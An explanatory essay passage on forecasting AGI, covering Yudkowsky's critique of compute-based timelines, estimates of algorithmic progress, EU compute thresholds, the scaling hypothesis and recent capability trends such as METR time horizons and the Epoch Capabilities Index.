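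The ARC tests cannot measure learning separately from the advantages a solver starts with. People see a grid as a picture and notice a square or a reflection at a glance. In ARC-AGI-3 the model receives each frame as text, a 64-by-64 grid of numbers that stand for colours, and has to find the objects in it. Part of the early human lead may have come from eyesight that suits the format. Chollet accepts that every solver needs some starting knowledge, and he limits what his tests require to the kind that human infants have, so that people and machines can be compared from a known starting point.

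The program in Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* gives an idea of how much that knowledge helps. It has no neural network and searches for a short rule that explains the examples, guided by hand-written detectors for core-knowledge patterns. It solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each, while the third-placed team in the 2025 competition solved 12.64% of a different, hidden set. Well-chosen built-in knowledge and a cheap search can therefore match a score that won a prize a year earlier. That score is still far below 95.8%, so most of the test requires something more.

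A more serious problem is that developers can generate thousands of similar puzzles and train on those, as the 2025 winners did. Hiding the test puzzles stops developers from memorising the answers, but it doesn't prevent this kind of practice. Chollet's formula counts the practice as experience and lowers the score, whereas the leaderboard doesn't penalise it.

The same gap affects Astra's result. ARC-AGI-3 counts the moves a player makes inside a game, but not the experience the player had beforehand, such as Astra's training or a tester's years of playing video games. Astra needed less experience of these games than people did. Judging whether it is also the more intelligent learner by Chollet's formula would require knowing how much of its training resembled these games.

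## Why the resources needed depend on what builders know

Some of the gains described so far, such as Chinchilla's over the larger Gopher, came from better methods, not more resources. Yudkowsky argues that such improvements make it impossible to use a quantity of resources to predict when AGI will arrive. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he makes this argument in an imaginary conversation with Moravec in 1988 and with Open Philanthropy, Cotra's employer, in 2020.

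### What sets the date

The argument runs as follows:

- The date of AGI depends on available computation, on knowledge about building minds, and on how much computation AGI takes at each level of that knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the available computation.
- The brain doesn't fill the gap. It shows how much computation evolution's design uses, and engineers will use a different design.
- Ignorance of any one input is enough to spoil the date, however carefully a forecaster estimates the others.

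As a formula, AGI becomes possible in the first year t when

C(t) ≥ C\*(K(t))

C(t) is the computation that builders can afford in year t, and K(t) is what they know. C\* is the least computation that people with that knowledge would need to build an AGI. Moravec, Kurzweil and Cotra all had good data on C, but Yudkowsky complains that they had almost none on C\*.

He illustrates this with a joke law, under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even someone who knew the law was true could not work out when the world would end without knowing today's minimum.

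Yudkowsky does think AGI will come eventually. As knowledge accumulates, AGI requires less computation, and the supply of computation is rising, so at some point the supply must meet the requirement. When that happens depends on how the requirement falls. In the invented example below, affordable computation grows tenfold every two years, and AGI at first needs a million times more computation than anyone can afford.

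| Year | Affordable (FLOP) | Needed, if constant | Needed, if it falls tenfold every two years | Needed, if a discovery in year 3 cuts it 100,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10³² | 10³² | 10³² |
| 2 | 10²⁷ | 10³² | 10³¹ | 10³² |
| 3 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 10³² | 3 × 10³⁰ | 10²⁷ |
| 6 | 10²⁹ | 10³² | 10²⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| 12 | 10³² | 10³² | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
| AGI possible in | | Year 12 | Year 6 | Year 3 |

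A forecaster who knows the rates can calculate when AGI will become possible if the resources required stay constant or fall smoothly. But if a discovery suddenly cuts the requirement, AGI becomes possible when the discovery is made. If the same discovery came in year 8, AGI would become possible that year, and nobody could have predicted this even with a perfect graph of computing power.

The requirement can also be infinite if nobody knows a method that improves with more computation. Yudkowsky describes AI in 2007 as close to this. Netflix was running a million-dollar competition to predict how people would rate films, and that year's winning entry averaged the predictions of 107 models. Training one much larger model would not have helped, because wider neural networks gained little and deeper ones didn't work.

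What builders know even determines which resource a forecaster should count. When Moravec was writing, few AI systems had a long training phase. Programmers wrote a chess program, for example, and then ran it, so he had little reason to count training. Cotra's figure corrects his only if AGI comes from a method that needs enormous amounts of training.

Yudkowsky's argument against using the brain as a guide is less secure. He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast AGI for the year when computers could first draw 20 watts, because chips and neurons use energy so differently. He expects AGI to use computation just as differently from the brain. But computation has been a much better proxy for AI's abilities than electricity. Feeding more power to the same program doesn't make it smarter, whereas training larger networks with more computation has improved AI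 fairly regularly for over a decade. That record makes it reasonable to treat C as important, though we can't tell from it where C\* lies.

### Testing a fixed figure

Suppose somebody says AGI takes 10³⁰ FLOP, without naming a method. That much computation isn't sufficient, since the idle data centre from the first section could use 10³⁰ FLOP just to count. It isn't necessary either if a sufficiently clever person could write a small, efficient program for AGI. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* records Yudkowsky's guess that a human programmer could fit human-level AGI on a home computer from 1995, and that a superintelligent one could fit it on a 286, a processor from the 1980s. Nobody has written such a program, so his guess doesn't refute the figure, but anyone defending the figure would have to rule out the possibility of one.

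*Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* also looks for thresholds that hold for any program. It proposes a hypothetical function that determines whether AGI could arise on a computer, given its architecture, speed, memory and running time. According to the post, the Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer with 64 kilobytes of memory and a speed of about 25,000 FLOP/s, almost certainly couldn't run an AGI, because a typical vocabulary of 20,000 words would not fit in its memory without compression, even with no definitions. The post places the ten fastest supercomputers of 2023 at the other extreme. They almost certainly could run one, with speeds of at least 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, or at least 2.4 trillion times that of the Commodore.

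The argument from vocabulary depends on memory, not on how much anyone knows about AI, so it could support a true minimum. But that minimum is useless for forecasting, because a cheap phone exceeds it many times over. The post's evidence about larger machines depends much more on knowledge. The post describes the Cray-1, a 1975 supercomputer, as reasonably safe, partly because programmers have had that much computing power for decades without producing an AGI. But those programmers may not have known how to build one.

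An estimate of the resources needed can be both precise and true if it specifies what builders know, as in "10³⁴ FLOP with the algorithms of 2020". Cotra's estimates have this form. They give the compute that one method would need, and a forecaster still has to judge whether that method works and whether one that needs less compute will appear first.

### Karnofsky's defence of the anchors as bounds

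Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, accepts much of this criticism in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He thinks that transformative AI almost certainly won't come from the brute-force training whose requirements Cotra estimated. He also agrees that computation is probably not the only obstacle, since builders need suitable data and some way for an AI to practise the hardest tasks many times. He says that a climate model includes every major influence on temperature, whereas Cotra's model leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter.

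He values the model because it shows when computation will be plentiful. If by some date there is enough computation to run even wasteful methods, and researchers have also had decades to find better ones, it would be surprising for AI still to fall short.

| Year | What becomes affordable in Cotra's model | Karnofsky's probability of transformative AI by then | Range he finds defensible |
|---|---|---|---|
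| 2036 | Enough training on some plausible assumptions | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | Training models ten times the size of a brain on very demanding tasks | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | As many computations as all animals in history have performed | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

Karnofsky uses Cotra's figures as a ceiling on C\*. If brute force would work with a certain amount of computation, AGI becomes possible no later than the year when somebody can afford that amount. The true requirement may be far lower, so the ceiling doesn't give an earliest date, and his limit of 50% for 2036 needs separate support. He argues that 15 years might be too short to assemble the right training data, and says he saw no particular reason to expect a completely new kind of AI by then. Many forecasters in 2026 would put the probability above his limit.

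In his dialogue, Yudkowsky argues that Cotra's calculation gives a "soft upper bound" only if her method can produce human-level intelligence at all, which he thought it probably couldn't. He suspected that a scaled-up copy of GPT-3's design would stop improving soon after GPT-3, at about the level one would expect of GPT-4. Models have since gone far beyond GPT-4, but their developers also added new training methods and long reasoning before each answer, so nobody has tested exactly what he described. Karnofsky's claim is also broader, since it requires only that something fairly close to current methods will work, with the help of decades of improvements.

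The imaginary Open Philanthropy then objects that Yudkowsky can't say both that its method might fail no matter how many resources are used and that its date is predictably too late. He concedes that there is "some justice" in this. He then separates his claim that the biological figures provide very little information about the date from his independent view that AGI will come sooner than 2050.

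### Alexander's verdict in 2026

Alexander reviewed Cotra's calculation for Astral Codex Ten and thinks that no new kind of AI has yet superseded it. He found two points where otherwise steady trends sped up. Training runs began to grow faster around 2010, before Cotra wrote, and the length of task that AI could complete began to rise faster around 2024, when models started to reason at length before answering. He doesn't think the 2024 change was big enough to count as the new paradigm that Yudkowsky had in mind.

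In 2021 Yudkowsky gave mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of a network for each piece of text, as an example of a technique that could upset Cotra's forecast if it worked well enough, though he didn't particularly expect it to. Developers have since adopted it widely, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that it only halves the computation needed. Cotra's model already allowed for a halving every two or three years.

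Alexander nevertheless credits Yudkowsky with being right that the 2050s were too late an estimate. Yudkowsky reasoned that either existing methods would succeed quickly or, if they were going to take until the 2050s, somebody would find a faster method first. Alexander thinks existing methods are succeeding quickly.

Yudkowsky had also predicted that people in 2040 would look back and say that everything had followed a trend, though nobody could have said in advance which one. That prediction is partly unfair to Cotra, who chose her trends in 2020. But her largest error was about algorithmic progress, which Yudkowsky said nobody knew how to graph.

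### How fast the requirement falls

Nobody can observe C\* for AGI, because nobody knows how to build AGI, however many resources they have. Researchers instead choose a result that AI systems have already achieved and measure how the computation needed to achieve it falls over time. They do this in three main ways.

- They retrain old and new models to the same level of performance and compare the computation used. The study of image classifiers on which Cotra relied did this and found a 44-fold fall from 2012 to 2019.
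- They collect the published results of many models and fit a formula that separates the effect of computation from that of the year. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this for hundreds of models.
- They group models by benchmark score and track how cheaply later developers reach a score that others reached before. This is called catch-up progress.

Most published estimates are that the computation needed for a given result falls around threefold or fourfold a year. Ho and colleagues found that it halved every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold fall each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with a rate of about threefold a year, calculated from the falling price of using open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. It also cites a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

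*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a far higher estimate. The post comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. The median across its groups of models is 16-fold a year, and the 60 in the title isn't its main estimate. The post's forecast for the following year is about 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

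The differences are enormous over several years. The last column gives the time in which each rate would reduce a requirement a millionfold.

| Estimate | Fall per year | Years to fall a millionfold |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 times | 13 |
| Amodei | 4 times | 10 |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 5 |
| MIRI, title | 60 times | 3.4 |

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Matching an earlier result is easier than setting a new record, because the later developer knows it can be done and can often learn from the earlier model. A high rate of catch-up therefore doesn't mean the best AI systems are improving as fast. A commenter on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought rates of 16 to 26 were reasonable, perhaps slightly high, for the cost of reaching a benchmark score, but overstated algorithmic progress. Later models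 are more likely to have trained for the benchmark, or even to have seen its questions. They are also more likely to reason at length before answering, which moves some computation from training to use.

The lower estimates have problems too. Later models usually also used more computation, so it is hard to tell what made them better. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Whitfill which suggests that correcting for this could cut Ho and colleagues' estimate of the total gain to about a tenth. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that progress is very fast, at several-fold a year and possibly tenfold or more, but that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. It adds that most of the gain may have come from better data, in which case "algorithmic progress" is the wrong name for it.

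The rate also depends on the task. Alexander reports that it varies about tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and hard ones. AGI would be harder than any task in these studies, so forecasters would still have to guess C\* even if they could measure past progress perfectly.

### Savings that grow with scale

All these estimates treat better algorithms as a multiplier. If algorithms become three times as efficient, a small laboratory and a large company should both need a third of the computation they needed before. Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that the most important improvement of the past decade didn't reduce computation by the same proportion at small and large scales.

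Researchers tried to account for Ho and colleagues' estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models, removing one modern improvement at a time and measuring how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same error. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested made a modern model 7.9 times as efficient as the best kind of model from 2012. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they didn't test, the total gain was about 76-fold.

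They then compared how old and new designs improve as they grow. The older design was the LSTM, or long short-term memory network, which reads text in order and carries a running summary forward. Transformers, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, let the network look back directly at every earlier word. For each design, error falls with training compute according to a scaling law:

error = 1.9 + constant × compute^(−a)

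The 1.9 is an estimate of the error that remains however large the model becomes, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The exponent a says how quickly the rest of the error shrinks. If a transformer has a larger exponent, b, then for equal performance

LSTM compute ÷ transformer compute = constant × (transformer compute)^(b/a − 1)

If the exponents a and b are equal, the transformer saves the same proportion at every size. If b were 25% larger than a, the saving would grow tenfold with each 10,000-fold increase in computation.

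The transformer's exponent was larger than the LSTM's. At a fairly easy target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer, and at a harder one it needed 29 times as much. Extending the curves to the amounts of computation typical of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. By contrast, a modern transformer and one without the improvements made since 2017 had nearly the same exponent, so those improvements save about the same proportion of computation at any size.

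Gundlach and colleagues used these curves to reconstruct the gain at the scale of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in their calculation:

| Change | Reduction in computation |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times |
| Dividing computation between model size and data as Chinchilla did | 3.7 times |
| Improvements that save the same proportion at any size | 2.6 times |
| All together | About 3,360 times |

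The first two changes both save more at larger scales, and on a logarithmic scale they make up 88% of the total. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure. For a tiny training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give.

These results support one of Yudkowsky's objections to Cotra. He pointed out that if algorithms improved as slowly as she assumed, 2017 methods without transformers should have matched GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with only about twice the computation, which he found implausible. The results suggest a factor of about 77 at the scale of 2017.

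The results also undermine any single rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose developers train ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers without changing the algorithm. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM of the same performance, because the LSTM falls further behind as scale increases. But they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so the growth is zero by that comparison. A forecaster who extends the 63% into the future would be counting progress that makes no difference to anyone already using transformers.

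### Why computation and knowledge don't come apart

If the savings from a discovery grow with scale, C and K in the formula at the start of this section are not separate quantities, because the amount a discovery saves depends on how much computation its users have. The transformer, for example, greatly reduced the computation needed to train a large language model but not a tiny one. Forecasters calculate effective compute by multiplying computation by a fixed algorithmic gain, so their result is only an approximation.

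Computation also affects what people discover. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* puts the transformer's gain at 10 to 50 times at large scale. It also reports that some improvements of this kind did little or even made models worse when researchers tried them with little computation. A laboratory with only small computers could test such an idea and reject it. A limit on computation, whether from regulation or a chip shortage, might then slow the growth of knowledge as well.

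A commenter on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* had made a similar point against Yudkowsky. More computation lets researchers run more experiments and consider methods that would otherwise need too much computing power. Since computation has grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, the commenter thought computation deserved the most attention in a forecast. If so, forecasters can learn something about knowledge too from a graph of computing power, and Yudkowsky was too quick to treat knowledge as a separate unknown.

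But computing power alone doesn't predict particular inventions. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale came from replacing an earlier architecture with the transformer. A forecaster in 2012 who knew exactly how computing power would grow could not have predicted from that alone that the transformer would arrive in 2017, or how much computing power it would save. People who think AGI needs a new mechanism can fairly cite this as an example of how much a mechanism can matter. Those who favor scale can answer that the transformer became so valuable only because developers had enough computing power to use it well.

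The strength of this evidence is uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, which by the formulas in the previous section takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate the curves across about five orders of magnitude to reach the scale of 2023. Their main conclusion, that changes whose savings grow with scale account for most of the gain, held when they varied the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, but the exact multipliers are sensitive to that difference. They also acknowledge that researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers well but have put much less effort into LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap.

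They also didn't experiment with different training data. If Epoch AI is right that data quality drove most of the recent progress, these experiments miss an important cause of it. Their method couldn't easily detect the effect of data quality, because a model's error at predicting text depends on which text it has to predict.

### Compute thresholds in law

Governments also use compute thresholds, but to regulate models rather than to define or forecast AGI. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer then has to test the model, reduce risks to society at large, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

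The figure is meant to pick out models that deserve closer attention. A developer whose model exceeds the figure can argue that the model doesn't have such capabilities. The European Commission can add a model that falls below it, and can change the figure as algorithms and hardware improve.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, shows why the law needs that flexibility. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is well below the threshold, yet in DeepSeek's own tests the model beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks, even though Llama was trained with about ten times as much computation.

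In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the AI researcher Sara Hooker (2024) argues that fixed compute thresholds will probably fail to reduce risk because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models often outperform larger ones from a few years earlier, and training compute doesn't reflect improvements made after training. She recommends adjusting the thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

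In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend the figure as a first filter. Developers can estimate training compute before they begin, outsiders can check it, and only well-funded developers can afford enough to exceed the threshold. Heim and Koessler agree that the figure is a crude guide to risk and shouldn't by itself determine which precautions a developer must take. They want regulators to use it to choose which models to examine, and to base further requirements on the results.

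Hooker's criticism is strongest against a compute threshold that nobody updates. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a result that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 takes about 4 × 10²³ in 2027, so a model that achieves it would fall below the original threshold. The Commission can respond by lowering the threshold or by designating models individually, because the law uses 10²⁵ FLOP only as a sign of capability.

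## The case that general methods and scale are enough

The scaling hypothesis is that known general learning methods will reach AGI once they have enough resources. If the resources AGI needs depend on what builders know, a believer in scale can answer that builders already know enough. The hypothesis doesn't define AGI by its resources or imply that any program would reach AGI on a large enough computer. On this view the mechanism matters, but people have already found an adequate one, so what remains is mostly to add computation and data.

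### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument for general methods is *The Bitter Lesson*, by the reinforcement learning researcher Sutton (2019). He finds the same pattern repeatedly in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Then progress levels off, and a method with less built-in knowledge overtakes theirs by using more computation. Sutton thinks they keep making this mistake because computing power hardly changes during one research project but grows enormously over a slightly longer period.

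He gives four cases:

- Chess. Most researchers wanted programs to use human understanding of the game, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov by searching through enormous numbers of moves.
- Go. The same thing happened 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves.
- Speech recognition. In a competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat programs that relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.
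- Vision. Early programs looked for edges and simple solid shapes. Neural networks with very few built-in assumptions now do much better.

Sutton concludes that search and learning are the two methods that seem to improve indefinitely with more computation. He advises building machines that can make discoveries, without building in the discoveries people have already made.

This record is a good reason to favour general methods over hand-written knowledge, but it is weaker evidence that current general methods are enough for AGI. In all four cases, success was easy to judge because the program won the game or got the word or label right. Somebody also had to invent each winning method, so a person who thinks AGI needs an undiscovered learning algorithm can accept the whole lesson. Sutton himself later criticised large language models.

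### What a scaling law predicts

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave believers in scale a formula. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. For each model they measured the error at predicting the next token, which is low when the model has given a high probability to the token that actually comes next. When they divided the computation well between model size and data, the error followed a power law:

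error = (2.7 × 10²⁸ ÷ training compute in FLOP)^0.05

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The division gives about 90,000, and raising that to the power 0.05 gives an error of about 1.77. This is equivalent to the uncertainty in a choice among e^1.77, or about 5.9, equally likely tokens. With ten times the computation, the error falls by a factor of 10^0.05, or 11%, to about 1.58, equivalent to a choice among 4.8 tokens. Halving the error would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times the computation.

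These returns were small but regular. The relation held across eight orders of magnitude of training compute, so a developer could estimate how well a much larger model would perform before paying to train it. The models' error on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, fell in parallel.

The formula can't hold forever, because the error it predicts falls to zero, and Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten eventually. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a floor to the formula and treats such laws as local descriptions of the data, because the slope can differ from one setting to another. Part of Kaplan and colleagues' advice was also wrong. For ten times as much computing power, they recommended a model about five times larger and only twice as much data. The Chinchilla study later found that developers should roughly triple both.

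### From predicting text to general ability

A scaling law predicts how much error a model will make when predicting text, but AGI has to do much more than predict text. The argument therefore also needs the premise that a model can predict human writing really well only by learning to understand what people write about. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern calls this the pretraining thesis in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after GPT-3 came out in 2020. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

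Gwern follows a model through its training, measuring error in bits per character:

| Error | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 bits | Nothing |
| About 5 | Which letters and spaces are common |
| 3 to 4 | Spelling and punctuation |
| Under 3 | Which words tend to appear together |
| About 2 | Enough grammar and fact for some sentences to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | Passages that sound human for a few sentences |
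| About 0.7 | What people manage |

The errors that remain near the end of training include forgetting that a character has died or that ice cream in a freezer doesn't melt. Fixing them hardly changes the model's average prediction error. For example, a model that always chose the right pronoun for "Janelle" would improve on one that guessed between "he" and "she" by less than 0.02 bits per character. Gwern argues that these last small improvements take the most intelligence.

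He also explains why a model might learn a general method instead of memorising. A network can store thousands of sums in less space than a procedure for addition needs, so memorising works well early on. But the internet contains far too many sums to store, so with enough data, reducing the error takes less space with the procedure than with memorising.

Gwern distinguishes two versions of the scaling hypothesis. In the strong version, once builders have one architecture that scales well, they can simply train larger networks on more varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge. The weak version, which he attributes to DeepMind in 2020, also relies on large amounts of computation, but builders still have to invent several algorithms, roughly one for each part of a mammal's brain.

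Gwern called the pretraining thesis "logically impeccable" but had never found it convincing. Perfect prediction might require understanding, but a real model's predictions could stop far short of perfect. There might be too little text, the model might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason, or its architecture might be incapable of abstraction. GPT-3 changed his mind because it could pick up a new task from a few examples, though nobody had designed it to do so. He knew of nobody who had predicted when this ability would appear. Nobody could have worked that out from the scaling law, since a given fall in average error might come from better reasoning or from knowing more football scores.

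*larger language models may disappoint you* says that large language models were a huge advance but argues that the smallest of them already achieved most of it. If so, scale mostly makes existing abilities more reliable.

Greater reliability might matter a great deal, though. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2022), in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, points out that a model that is right 95% of the time may go wrong in a conversation of more than 20 steps. If every step must succeed, its chance of getting through 20 is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The number of steps it can take with an even chance of making no mistake is

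steps = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(chance of getting one step right)

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 14 steps without a mistake. At 99% accuracy the number rises to about 69 steps, and at 99.9% to about 693. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects one. Even so, it suggests how a modest fall in the error rate could turn a model that answers questions into one that completes long jobs.

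Barak doubted that scale alone could achieve such reliability at an acceptable cost. He guessed that a model able to replace many office workers would need 10 to 100 trillion parameters. Because the training data has to grow with the model, he estimated that training would cost $50 billion at the smaller size and a hundred times as much, $5 trillion, at the larger. He concluded that useful general AI was probably achievable but would take "more than sheer scale".

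### The record since GPT-4

METR's time horizons measure how well AI systems can finish long tasks. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length, measured in human time, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. Epoch AI uses the logarithm of the horizon when it tests for acceleration, because the logarithm rises at a roughly steady rate.

METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, reports a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, a 61-fold increase in 29 months. That is a doubling about every five months. The doubling time has been 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

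These measurements no longer show how good the best systems are. In May 2026, METR gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires some tasks shorter than that and some longer, and METR has too few that are long enough for the best models to fail. Its chart therefore can't show whether the trend has since continued, slowed or sped up.

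The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more kinds of work. Epoch AI combines each model's scores on at least four benchmarks, drawn from a pool of more than three dozen. It estimates how hard each benchmark is using models tested on several benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Globaia, which republishes the data. The scores below come from Epoch AI, with Astra's taken from its *Data Insights*.

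| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9 to 139.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | Not given |

The best score on the index has risen fairly steadily since late 2024, at about 14 points a year. This supports the view that current methods would keep working over the view that they would stall at about the level of GPT-4. But the index has no mark for human level, so it can't show how far current systems are from it. It also doesn't separate the effect of more computation from the effects of better data and algorithms, all of which improved together.

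Benchmarks may also overstate the models' abilities. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six of them real tasks from its own work. According to its *Our latest work*, none met the standard it expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on the index.

### Reasoning models: more resources or a new mechanism?

Much of the recent rise came from reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024. Developers train them much as DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning on problems that have checkable answers. The model writes out its reasoning, and training strengthens the kinds that lead to right answers. The model learns to try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. Once trained, it may write thousands of tokens before it answers, so it also uses more inference compute.

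DeepSeek's models show the effect with little else changing, because the company built its reasoning model R1 on the same pretrained network as DeepSeek-V3. V3 scores 133.1 on the ECI, and R1, released less than a month later, scores 139.7. At the 6 points a year that Epoch AI measures for non-reasoning models, that gain would have taken more than a year. The comparison between 14 and 6 points a year is less controlled, because the record for non-reasoning models ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, by which time developers were moving their effort to reasoning.

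In one sense, reasoning models just use more resources. Reinforcement learning is decades old, the network is still a transformer, and its abilities improve with more computation in training and in use. These models also fit *The Bitter Lesson* well, since they learn how to search for an answer instead of following a strategy that someone wrote. In 2020, Gwern asked whether GPT-3 would lead to a much larger model of text, images and video at the centre of an agent trained by reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks. The answer "Roughly, yes" was added to his essay in a 2025 note.

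On the other hand, developers could not have achieved the same improvement in 2022 by spending more on the methods they were using. Someone had to find out how to make this kind of training work on language models. No scaling law from 2020 covers it, and it changed the rate of progress. Reasoning models are therefore evidence against the narrow claim that AGI needs only larger text predictors, or at least against the claim that larger text predictors are the quickest way there. They are much weaker evidence against the broader claim that AGI needs only general methods of learning and search.

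A reasoning model's parameters still stop changing when training ends, as GPT-4's did, so it depends on a harness to carry anything over to the next day. Many mechanism accounts are concerned with this limitation.

Believers in scale now usually defend the broader claim. In *Three Observations* (2025), Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, which he listed as training compute, data and inference compute. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that AI's improvement since 2020 has come from computation, with better algorithms multiplying its effect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of research and large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Not every early believer still holds the view. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder whom Gwern named as an early believer, told the podcaster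 Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the field was leaving an age of scaling and returning to an age of research.

The broader claim is easier to defend partly because it is vaguer. If its supporters count every successful technique as scaling after the fact, nothing can refute the claim. To test it, they have to say in advance which methods it covers. For late 2026, a fair list would be pretraining on text, images and video; reinforcement learning on many tasks; and long reasoning before each answer.

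### GPT-5 against GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was a test of larger pretraining. The blogger tmychow writes in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* that it used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. Many people found it disappointing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an Epoch analyst who believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

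But GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the trend predicted. To estimate the gain to expect from ten times the computation, tmychow used Meta's Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and came out within eight months, so methods had little time to improve.

Scores on the ECI show a similar pattern. Llama 3.1 came in three sizes, each trained on about the same amount of text, so training compute rises in proportion to the number of parameters. The 8-billion-parameter version scores 115.4 and the 405-billion-parameter version scores 129.0, a gain of 13.6 points for about 50 times the compute, or 8 points for each tenfold increase. GPT-4.5 scored 11.4 points more than GPT-4. That is 3.4 points more than a tenfold increase would give at the Llama rate, and two years of other improvements could explain the difference. The intervals around these scores are wide, so the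 agreement is only rough.

GPT-5 then scored 12.4 points more than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute. Until 2024, developers typically spent about a hundred times as much on pretraining as on post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. New reasoning techniques then let them match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch's illustration, a model that needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training now needs $20 million of pretraining and the same amount of post-training. Epoch thinks OpenAI applied these techniques to a smaller model because applying them at GPT-4.5's size would have taken more time, experiments and data than OpenAI had.

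More training compute therefore does not always mean a more capable model. At the Llama rate of 8 points for each factor of ten, GPT-5's lead equalled the gain expected from about 35 times as much computation. A threshold of, say, 10²⁷ FLOP based on the methods behind GPT-4.5 would have been off by one or two orders of magnitude within six months. That error is serious for a forecast about the next few years but small compared with the differences between Cotra's anchors, which are up to 13 orders of magnitude apart.

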